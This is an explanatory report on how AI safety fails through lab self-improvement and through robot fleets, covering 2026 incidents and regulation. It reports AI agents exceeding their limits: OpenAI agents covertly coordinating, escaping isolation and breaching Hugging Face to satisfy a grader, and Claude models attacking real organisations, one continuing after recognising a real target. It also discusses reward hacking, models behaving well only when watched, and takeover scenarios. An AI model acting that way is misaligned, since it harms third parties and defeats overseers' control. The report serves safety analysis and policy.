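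*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Apollo Research, 2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would first be used inside the companies that build them. One of its main concerns is that a company might use a misaligned system, one that does not behave as its developers intend, in its own AI research. The system could then write training code, choose data or run tests for its successor. A flawed model can therefore affect the next one without ever being released, and outsiders might see no sign of the problem until a later model misbehaved in public.

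Companies can require a person to approve each important step, but approval may become a formality. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares the approver to a judge deciding on bail after software has labelled the defendant high-risk. Experienced judges tend to defer even to such simple systems. A researcher reviewing the safety of a more capable AI's plan for a still more capable successor would find it harder to object, especially if the software loop were running quickly.

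*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* reports that outside oversight of the models developers use internally remains limited. It recommends that developers disclose what these models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is responsible.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, a model that OpenAI never intended to release led an intrusion into another company's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first sign came on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal server. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they used the server to exchange messages and found ways to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May.

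On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server. The security team rebuilt it, accidentally wiping the agents' message board. The people leading the response didn't know that the board existed or what it meant, so OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests, which required the agents to break into practice software. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board. Agents that were stuck looked for answers on outside services, and from 10 July they used leaked credentials and previously unknown security flaws to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* reports that OpenAI later put the number of compromised services at four.

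Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, after agents had also gained deep access to OpenAI's own research systems. Staff connected the two events the next day, almost ten weeks after the first note.

OpenAI's explanation includes several of the faults that researchers had studied separately. Cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and training had reinforced it. The agents also reasoned a great deal about the grader. Some had read online that it checked how they found an answer as well as whether the answer was right. Most already had the right answer but kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy the check on how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include that check, and their scores didn't improve.

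The agents also rarely gave up. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a case of inheritance without any training. In a separate test, another internal model found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator rights.

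The agents' reasoning remained readable throughout. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then considered its goal. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since increased its scrutiny of the chain of thought and of the tools its agents use. This should catch a repeat of the behaviour, but a model that had learned to leave its shortcuts out of its reasoning might have revealed much less.

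OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

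| Model | What it did | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, entered a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 real systems ran | Considered that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
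| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic considers these cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. That is partly fair, since the models used access that had been left open and had been told to attack something. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising a real company. The newest of the three models behaved best, which Anthropic finds cautiously encouraging, though it notes that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison. SecurityWeek reports that a wider review found a fourth incident. In that case, the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning and raised the possibility that they belonged to an outsider in only 1%. It stopped when it ran out of computing budget.

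### Who notices, and how early

Few incidents are known on this path, but the number depends on who looks for them. Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read a thousand runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July only because another company's disclosure prompted it to look. The two victims it had managed to reach had noticed nothing. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* points out that the records that explain such an event may belong to the party that caused the harm, which may have no reason to read them.

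The developer therefore usually has the first evidence, but it isn't always the first to understand it. OpenAI had signs of trouble in May, but Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. All the damage was digital, with no injuries or stopped machines. Such harm is easier to overlook than a factory accident, and it can spread to several organisations at once.

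There were several warnings in 2026, so the year's events don't support the common worry that a large failure on this path could come without a small one first. Outlook Business' *OpenAI's AI models escaped a safety test and hacked Hugging Face* reports that Anthropic disclosed in April a test in which a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to escape an isolated computer and send a message. The model did so, then went beyond the request and reached the wider internet, although it breached no outside company. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot".

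These warnings were visible because the models did little to hide what they were doing. A more capable model that behaved well whenever it expected to be graded could pass its tests, help train its successors, and then act differently once oversight was weak. Højmark and colleagues describe this as the limiting case of reward-seeking. The late version of o3 shows one part of this pattern, since its good behaviour depends on what it predicts will score well. None of the 2026 incidents shows the full pattern, and Anthropic found no evidence in its three cases of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Nobody has observed a large failure without warning, so that possibility is an inference from these experiments.

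### Whether AI can speed up safety work too

The main reply to these concerns is that the software loop can improve safety research too. AI agents can read far more test transcripts than people can, so they are well suited to searching 141,006 runs. They can also test other models. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to question other models and find behaviours that the researchers had planted. The trained model matched the larger Opus 4.6 overall and scored 72.7 against 68.0 for audit quality.

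In early attempts, the auditor learned to make up alarming findings when the researchers rewarded them, and to state conclusions it hadn't established when they rewarded correct verdicts. Training improved once a judge compared pairs of investigations, and the auditor raised few false alarms once the researchers included models with nothing to find. Safety work by AI can therefore suffer from the same reward problem as the models it is meant to check, although in this case people noticed and corrected it.

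Good behaviour may carry over from one situation to another, as bad behaviour can. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that call for beneficial traits improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training. The gains persisted under adversarial pressure. If such traits last, a new model could inherit them along with its predecessor's abilities.

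Reward-seeking could limit these gains. Højmark and colleagues warn that training a reward-seeking model against its bad behaviour may only teach it what scores well in that setting, without changing its goals. They cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Some training carries over widely, but developers can't yet rely on this.

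Conitzer doubts that safety research can be handed over to AI completely. If people build an AI to do all later alignment research and then step back, building it is their last alignment work, and they have to get it right without knowing what later systems will be like. Conitzer thinks such a safeguard is better than nothing but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". The objection is weaker while people keep checking the results. They can plant flaws in a model, as Rosu and Wang did, and count how many the AI auditors find. AuditBench, a benchmark Rosu and Wang cite, ran this kind of test on models hardened against detection, and the auditing systems developers use today largely failed.

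## How safety fails when AI grows through factories and robots

Accidents on the manufacturing path have mostly been physical and fairly small, and workers, passengers or passers-by have often noticed them first. A worker knows at once if a robot has crushed their hand, whereas an auditor may miss a hidden flaw in a model. The manufacturing path could also produce larger failures, some with little or no warning.

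| Failure | Has it happened? | Likely first sign |
|---|---|---|
| One machine injures someone | Yes, for decades | The injury |
| Many machines share a fault | Yes, in robotaxis | A run of similar incidents, or many breakdowns at once |
| Someone takes over connected machines remotely | Yes, in research tests and small attacks | Odd behaviour, or nothing |
| Automated production becomes too costly to switch off | No | Officials find a fault but let the machines keep running |
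| A misaligned AI or a hostile group directs a large stock of machines | No | Possibly nothing |

The best evidence on shared faults comes from robotaxis, the machines now in use that most resemble those the manufacturing loop would produce in large numbers. Robotaxis already run learned software, work among the public and receive fleet-wide updates, while most factory robots still repeat fixed movements. However, roads present different hazards from assembly lines.

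### Injuries by a single machine

In a typical fatal accident, someone steps within reach of a robot arm and the arm continues its programmed movement. *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in 26 years. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of them. In 78%, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim, often during maintenance.

Nonfatal severe injuries from robots are also fairly rare. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) found 77 robot accidents, about ten a year, in the reports that employers sent to OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mainly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026) counts 9,034 severe injury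 reports for a single year, so robots probably account for about one in a thousand. The true share may be higher, because an employer's short description may not mention the robot.

The largest collection of robot injury claims comes from Ohio. For *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched the state insurer's records by keyword, and three reviewers read each possible case. They confirmed 1,076 claims. About 85% involved no more than a week off work, but six people were left permanently unable to work, and their claims made up almost half of the total cost. The claims cover a broad range of injuries. About a fifth were for strains and similar injuries, such as a bad back from lifting robot parts, and the robot had no power in 19% of all claims.

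The number of claims fell by 51% over the twenty years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have contributed. Robots became more common over the same period, so the risk per robot probably fell even further. However, American factories employed fewer people in 2020 than in 2001, and the pandemic closed many of them for part of 2020. The decline is consistent with industry learning from its accidents, but these figures can't show how much of it came from learning.

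This record is a poor guide to humanoid robots, partly because mobile robots of any kind were involved in only 6% of the Ohio claims. Factories have also traditionally kept people safe by caging the robot or cutting its power when someone comes close. But a humanoid is useful because it can move among people, and it may fall on them if it loses power.

Humanoid robots have hit children at public shows so far in 2026. At an amusement park in Xinjiang, a Unitree G1 was performing a martial arts routine when a kindergarten boy leaned in, and its spinning kick hit him in the stomach. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, reports that the boy was not seriously hurt, and that another G1 had injured a child with its arm while dancing at a festival in March. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that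 engineers said the robot in Xinjiang had worked "as intended". If they are right, checking the robot for defects would have found nothing wrong. The routine was dangerous because the robot couldn't recognise a child in its way and stop in time.

### The same fault in thousands of machines

In August 2025, the American robotaxi company Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from delaying priority vehicles, including buses. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, lists 3,067 affected vehicles and estimates that all of them had the defect. The older feature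 had not caused this behaviour before, so testing each part separately could easily have missed the fault.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release reached most of the fleet. In October, engineers noticed such cases had become more common and found the cause. They installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 citations for passing school buses, but had hit nobody.

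A calculation shows why a shared fault differs from ordinary breakdowns. Suppose a company has 10,000 robots, and each has a separate one-in-10,000 chance of developing a dangerous fault this year. Now suppose instead that all the robots receive one update, which has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing the fault.

| | Separate faults | One shared update |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of faulty robots | 1 | 1 |
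| Chance that no robot is faulty | 37% | 99.99% |
| Chance that ten or more are faulty | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Number faulty if the update is bad | – | 10,000 |

The two fleets have the same average, so a regulator who looked only at averages would treat them alike. The fleet with the shared update would have the better record in about 63% of years, and in nearly all the others neither fleet would have a faulty robot. But when faults are separate, a company can learn from one broken robot while nearly all the others still work, whereas a bad shared update gives every robot the fault before anyone can learn from it.

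The harm a shared fault causes depends on whether its trigger reaches the machines separately or all at once. Waymo's cars met school buses at different times and places, so the incidents were spread over several weeks. If each of 10,000 robots met a dangerous situation once in 10,000 days, there would be about one incident a day. If correcting all the robots took eight weeks from the first known case, as it did for Waymo's fleet, there would be about 56 incidents in that time. A trigger that reaches all the robots at once, such as a lost network connection, could cause 10,000 incidents within a minute.

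### A hundred taxis stopping at once

A smaller failure of this kind happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. that driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). At least 100 cars had stopped. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites local reports that some passengers stayed in the cars for nearly two hours. The doors worked, but some people were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

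Police reported no injuries. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) describes videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped taxis and suggests that system-wide failures may be harder for operators to handle than isolated accidents.

The most detailed explanation comes from a Chinese technology commentator rather than from Baidu or the police. In *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), 数智研究社 writes that the cars lost contact with the company's cloud computers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. The emergency button and the telephone on the back-seat screen didn't bring effective help. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) reports that Baidu hadn't published the specific cause as of early September.

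If that explanation is right, the cars followed a safety rule that makes sense for one vehicle. When a taxi's software can't work out what to do, the taxi is usually safer stopped than moving, but a hundred taxis stopped on the city's ring roads are a hazard to everyone else. Engineers who test one car at a time won't notice this hazard. A factory could have the same problem if all its mobile robots stopped in the aisles just as people needed to get out.

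An event outside the company can also trigger failures in many machines at once. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left Waymo cars stopped in traffic. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked streets in the city during the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, and that one drove over a lit firework and caught fire.

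### Remote takeover

Robots need network connections to receive updates, send back training data and let a person help when they get stuck. Each connection could give an attacker a way in. The danger became well known in 2015, when the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the mobile phone network while a journalist was driving it. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2024, attackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American homes and used the loudspeakers to shout abuse at the owners.

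Humanoids have had similar weaknesses. In September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up system of several Unitree robots, including the G1. It allowed someone nearby to take full control of a robot, which could then take over other Unitree robots within range. The connection's short range offers some protection to a robot alone in a house, but much less to dozens side by side in a factory or training centre. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems.

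Robots controlled by language models can also be misused without a break-in. In 2024, Alexander Robey and other researchers tested three such systems, including a commercial robot dog and a simulated self-driving car. They manipulated the text the models received and got all three to accept instructions to cause harm. Newer models may refuse more often. But a robot that accepts a harmful request can act on it immediately, while a chatbot produces text that a person still has to act on.

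*Embodied AI: Emerging Risks and Opportunities for Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) includes mass surveillance and physical harm from malicious use among the dangers of embodied AI. Surveillance may be the more likely use of a hijacked robot at present. The robot already carries cameras and microphones, and an attacker who only listens gives the owner no reason to suspect anything. A takeover that makes a robot move strangely is easier to notice, though staff may at first mistake it for a breakdown.

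Research on humanoid safety has concentrated on collisions and falls. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity. But cybersecurity also affects physical safety, because software often sets the limits on a robot's speed and force, and an attacker with full control might be able to remove them.

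The most damaging attack would use the manufacturer's own update system, because every robot is designed to accept what it sends. There is no known case of this happening to a fleet of humanoids. In the Waymo recalls, however, the company changed the behaviour of thousands of cars within days, and an intruder with the same access could, in principle, reach them just as quickly.

### Production that costs too much to switch off

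So far, authorities have been able to stop faulty robots because people could manage without them. Apollo Go suspended its whole service in Wuhan the day after the breakdown, and cars began to return only in August, in a few outer districts. China also suspended new robotaxi licences and stopped companies from adding vehicles to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reports that the authorities were granting permits again by July. Passengers had other taxis, buses and trains in the meantime.

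Suspending robots would be harder if they did most of the work. If robotaxis carried 2% of a city's passengers, the other services would have to carry about 2% more people during a suspension. If robotaxis carried 80%, the others would have to carry five times as many people. They probably couldn't, because many drivers would have found other jobs and the old vehicles would be gone.

Factories would lose know-how as well as labour, and a company that has run without technicians for ten years can't simply rehire them. Binder's model of an automated economy assumes factories without offices, and nobody would have a reason to build those factories for human operators. The industries in that model also depend on each other, so switching off the robots that make pump parts would eventually stop the power stations that use the pumps, and hospitals would lose electricity along with the factories.

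Fast growth would make even a short pause expensive. If an economy grows by 3% a year and a safety inspection halts growth for three months, the economy ends up about 0.7% smaller than it would have been. If the economy doubles every year, the same halt leaves it 16% smaller. A government worried about a rival would struggle to accept that loss over a fault that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

Nobody has observed this kind of dependence in an automated industry, so it remains a projection. The first sign would probably be a decision by officials to keep machines running despite a serious fault, because stopping them would do more immediate harm. Companies already keep machines in service when they consider a fault tolerable. Waymo's engineers found the school bus problem in October 2025, but its cars were still receiving citations for it in mid-November. The public could do without Waymo's service,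 and the pressure to keep running would be much greater if the machines supplied a city's food.

Partial shutdowns would help. When Waymo stopped using freeways in November 2026, it still provided more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets. A factory owner could suspend one task or one software version if the designers had made it possible to stop that part separately. Owners would have to pay for spare capacity and manual controls long before they needed them, and competitors who didn't buy them would have lower costs.

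### Machines under hostile direction

A misaligned AI confined to a data centre depends on people for electricity, repairs and new chips. If automated industry could supply all of these, the AI could keep operating without human cooperation, even after people tried to stop it. A hostile group, such as a few insiders at the company that controls the machines, could use the same industry to act without needing thousands of workers or soldiers to obey.

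Today's machines could not support either plan. Most industrial robots are arms fixed in place, which could damage products or injure the people beside them but couldn't leave the building. Humanoids can move around, but they are still few and generally less efficient than people. Robots also stop working without charging and maintenance, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco when they ran out of power.

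The danger would increase as robots took over more of the work of making and maintaining robots. Each step, such as having robots make parts, repair each other or run power stations, is valuable to an ordinary owner and need not look threatening, but it also removes a way for people to stop the whole system by withdrawing their labour. A safety inspector could watch the robots work perfectly for years and miss the risk, because it would lie in who or what gave them instructions.

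The software path's hidden faults therefore matter here too. An AI that directs a factory would probably be trained in the same ways as other models, and might behave well mainly because it expected someone to check its work. In the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI's agents, which had no machines to direct, entered other companies' computers while pursuing a test score. An agent with similar habits running a production line might disable a safety check that slowed production, without any wish to hurt people.

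A very capable AI could plausibly carry out a single attack without robots, such as shutting down a power grid, by stealing money, deceiving people or paying them to act on its behalf. But to survive after the attack, it would still need people or machines to keep the data centres running, and people might stop helping once they understood what had happened. In the long run it would depend on a large stock of robots, so this failure remains remote while robots are few and need people to look after them.

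### Whether visible accidents make this path safer

Some of these risks may seem easier to manage because factories take years to build and robot accidents are easy to see. People would have time to learn from small accidents before large ones became possible. With software self-improvement, they would have less time, and more of the failures would be hidden.

A connected fleet can spread a correction as fast as it spreads a fault. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on into a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if flooding was likely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the change covered all 3,791 affected vehicles. Human drivers can't learn this way, because they learn very little from one another's mistakes.

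Waymo had less success fixing how its cars handle roadworks. Six cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, so the company restricted freeway driving and made changes. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and had updated all of them by 29 June. But on 5 November, three cars entered another closure near Burlingame, and the next day a car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic.

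California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded by barring Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, as Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. Nobody was hurt in the November closures. A company should be able to learn from such frequent, small and highly visible failures, and Waymo corrected its software between incidents. The problem still returned, perhaps because "construction zone" covers a great variety of cones, signs and vehicles. Growth adds to this variety, and by August Waymo was operating in 15 American cities, where its cars kept encountering situations they weren't prepared to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

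Seeing an accident doesn't always reveal its cause. People in Wuhan could see the stopped taxis, but other companies can't check their own cars for the same weakness if Baidu doesn't say exactly what went wrong. Waymo's recall reports are more useful because they describe the behaviour and, in the school bus case, the change that produced it.

Even a deadly, widely reported accident may not prevent the next one. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people after flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Every 737 MAX had that software, but regulators sent pilots new instructions and let the aircraft keep flying. They grounded the whole fleet only after a second crash killed 157 people in Ethiopia five months later.

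Learning from accidents works best when failures are frequent, small and independent. When they aren't independent, a good safety record is much less informative. Waymo's fleet, for example, makes half a million trips a week. If failures were independent, then after a given number of trips without a serious one, we could be 95% confident that the chance of one per trip is below roughly three divided by that number. One clean week would put that limit at about one in 167,000. But all those trips test the same software. If the company sends out an update every two weeks, a clean year contains only 26 tests of whether an update will disable the fleet, which puts the limit at about 11% per update.

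Only part of this path is slow. A factory takes years to build, but an update can change what all its robots do overnight. Regulators therefore have more time to prepare for the number of robots than for changes in how the robots behave. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, argues that the greatest danger is rules falling behind the technology.

Companies can recover some of the benefits of independent failures by sending an update to a few machines first. This catches faults that appear quickly but is less useful against rare triggers. If 100 robots test an update for a week, and the dangerous situation occurs once in 10,000 robot-days, the chance that any of them will encounter it is only about 7%. Waymo's faulty release was dated 20 August 2025 and reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known school bus incident came a week after that.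 Longer trials and keeping part of the fleet on older software would both catch more faults. They would also delay improvements, including safety corrections, and sacrifice some of the speed that makes a connected fleet valuable to its owner.

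## Which rules and regulators each path meets

The stage at which a rule applies matters most when comparing the two paths. A company that sells a dangerous robot answers to safety agencies that have had their powers for decades. A laboratory whose AI agents help train their successor may not deal with a regulator until it releases a model, and most of the rules that apply earlier are new or disputed.

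| Stage | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | No general federal rule | Ethics review of some projects | Exempt from the AI Act |
| Internal use | California requires risk assessments | Outside the generative AI rules | Disputed |
| Release of a model | Government access, formally voluntary; state transparency laws | Safety assessment and filing for many public services | Risk assessment for the most capable models |
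| Sale of a machine | No advance approval for most products | Approval for cars; mostly voluntary standards for humanoids | Safety assessment, sometimes by an outside body |
| Operation | Federal agencies and state permits | Work-safety officials and local permits | National inspectors |
| After an accident | Deadlines from hours to weeks | Deadlines of hours | Deadlines of days for the most capable models |

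### Research

No American federal law requires a developer to get permission before training a model or letting AI agents do research. The EU's AI Act exempts research done before a model reaches the market. On paper, China regulates this stage the most. Since December 2023, organisations that do ethically sensitive research have needed their own ethics committee to review projects first, and projects on a government list also need a review by outside experts. The list includes highly autonomous decision systems for settings where people's safety or health is at risk. A robot's control software might fit that description, but an agent that designs training methods probably doesn't.

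### Internal use

California has the clearest rule on developers' internal use of their own models. Its Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must assess the risk of a catastrophe from their own use of these models. They send the state's emergency office a summary of these assessments every three months, unless they choose another reasonable schedule. Developers write the summaries themselves, and the law doesn't provide for inspectors to test the models. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. A commentary in Caixin Global contrasts these binding state laws with the federal government's reliance on voluntary cooperation.

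The 10^26 threshold is a poor fit for the software loop, which improves AI without much extra computing power. The best guess in Epoch AI's essay on algorithmic progress was that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, a model equal to one at California's threshold today could be trained next year with 10^25 calculations, without being covered by the law. The law would still cover the leading laboratories, because they use the savings to train better models with as much compute as they can get. The revenue threshold leaves a different gap, because a well-funded laboratory that kept all its models to itself might never reach $500 million in revenue.

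China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public and explicitly exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. A Chinese laboratory could therefore run the software loop for a long time without filing anything under these rules, although general laws on data and cybersecurity would still apply.

### Whether the EU's research exemption covers escaped agents

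In the EU, the legal status of internal use became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Article 2(8) of the AI Act, reproduced by the legal archive ETO AGORA, exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market or in service. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as testing that a company deliberately carries out there to gather data. Although the models reached real systems, neither company intended to test them there.

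Another exemption, Article 2(6), covers AI developed and used solely for scientific research. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that this exemption is narrow. It would cover a model built only for studying how models work, but not one that helps a company develop its next product. On this reading, the Act applies once a developer puts a system to work internally, even if nobody outside the company uses it.

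Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, supports both sides. The text published by the Future of Life Institute exempts developers from the rules when they use their own model only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It then says that models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". But it also excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market.

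The European Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this doesn't give companies legal certainty and that the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" around an agent that has left its test environment.

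Even Apollo Research's fairly broad reading might not cover the incidents. It includes models that a company has put to use, but excludes training and other earlier development. OpenAI's agents first misbehaved in a training run and broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The exemption for development is weaker for a model that already has customers. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the two models involved, and OpenAI had begun offering the GPT-5.6 series to selected organisations in June. If any of those organisations were in the EU, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that this model was still in development.

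The Commission is acting as though it has jurisdiction. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it documents voluntarily, but its AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as recounted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The European Commission's page on its scientific panel shows that it also called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control and recursive self-improvement. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January. People familiar with the case suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If that argument fails, Europe's most detailed AI law will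 barely cover internal research, where most of the software loop takes place.

### Release of a model

American federal policy focuses on the weeks before release. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their ability to attack or defend computers. A model excellent at AI research but ordinary at hacking might not qualify. Developers may ask for a decision while a model is under development, but the order does not require them to, and it expressly creates no licensing requirement.

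The government has used other powers to control releases. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, over fears that foreign adversaries could get round its safeguards, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and a related model on 12 June and restored them on 1 July. Later in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, reports that OpenAI did so under pressure and objected to such vetting becoming permanent.

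The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only" and says the administration reportedly completed it in August but didn't publish it. Companies therefore can't read the rules they are supposed to follow. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it calls this process arbitrary and suggests that the real reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. If so, the episode is poor evidence that the government can identify a dangerous model.

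An export order could in principle affect internal use too, because American laboratories employ many foreign researchers. But it wouldn't prevent American staff or the AI agents from continuing the research.

Congress has several AI bills to consider but has passed none. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, so it suits the software loop much better. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

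China requires companies to complete a safety assessment and filing before they offer the public an AI service that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots. Officials can refuse, and the James Madison Institute, an American think tank that opposes such controls, calls this a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may say. The assessment deals heavily with content, and a model that answers every political question acceptably could still bypass a permission check while training its successor.

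China's AI Safety Governance Framework, issued by a national standards committee in 2024 and expanded in 2025, discusses loss of control over AI and its misuse in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But it is guidance, so a company does not break the law by ignoring it.

In the EU, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations has systemic risk. Until August 2026, the Commission depended on voluntary access to the most advanced models, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* describes. It can now demand access, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* covers the detailed rules for doing so.

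Lawyers disagree about how strong these powers are. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex, says that the AI Office can't restrict models from the European market and that its strongest power is to impose fines. The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The word "request" explains much of the disagreement, because the main penalty for refusing is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even after a full withdrawal, the developer could keep using the model in its own research.

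### Sale of a machine

European law is the strictest of the three on selling robots, though its AI rules for them aren't ready. In July 2026, the European Union moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements for high-risk systems because applying both laws to one machine might cause overlaps. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* gives an autonomous anti-collision device as an example of AI that now falls mainly under the machinery rules. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must add the AI Act's relevant protections to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, so robot makers will work under it for about 18 months before the AI requirements must apply.

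From the start, the regulation requires an outside body to assess safety functions whose behaviour is "self-evolving" through machine learning. This requirement clearly covers a robot that adjusts its own safety behaviour as it works. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a robot that never learns by itself but receives a newly trained model from its manufacturer every two weeks, which is how most fleet learning works.

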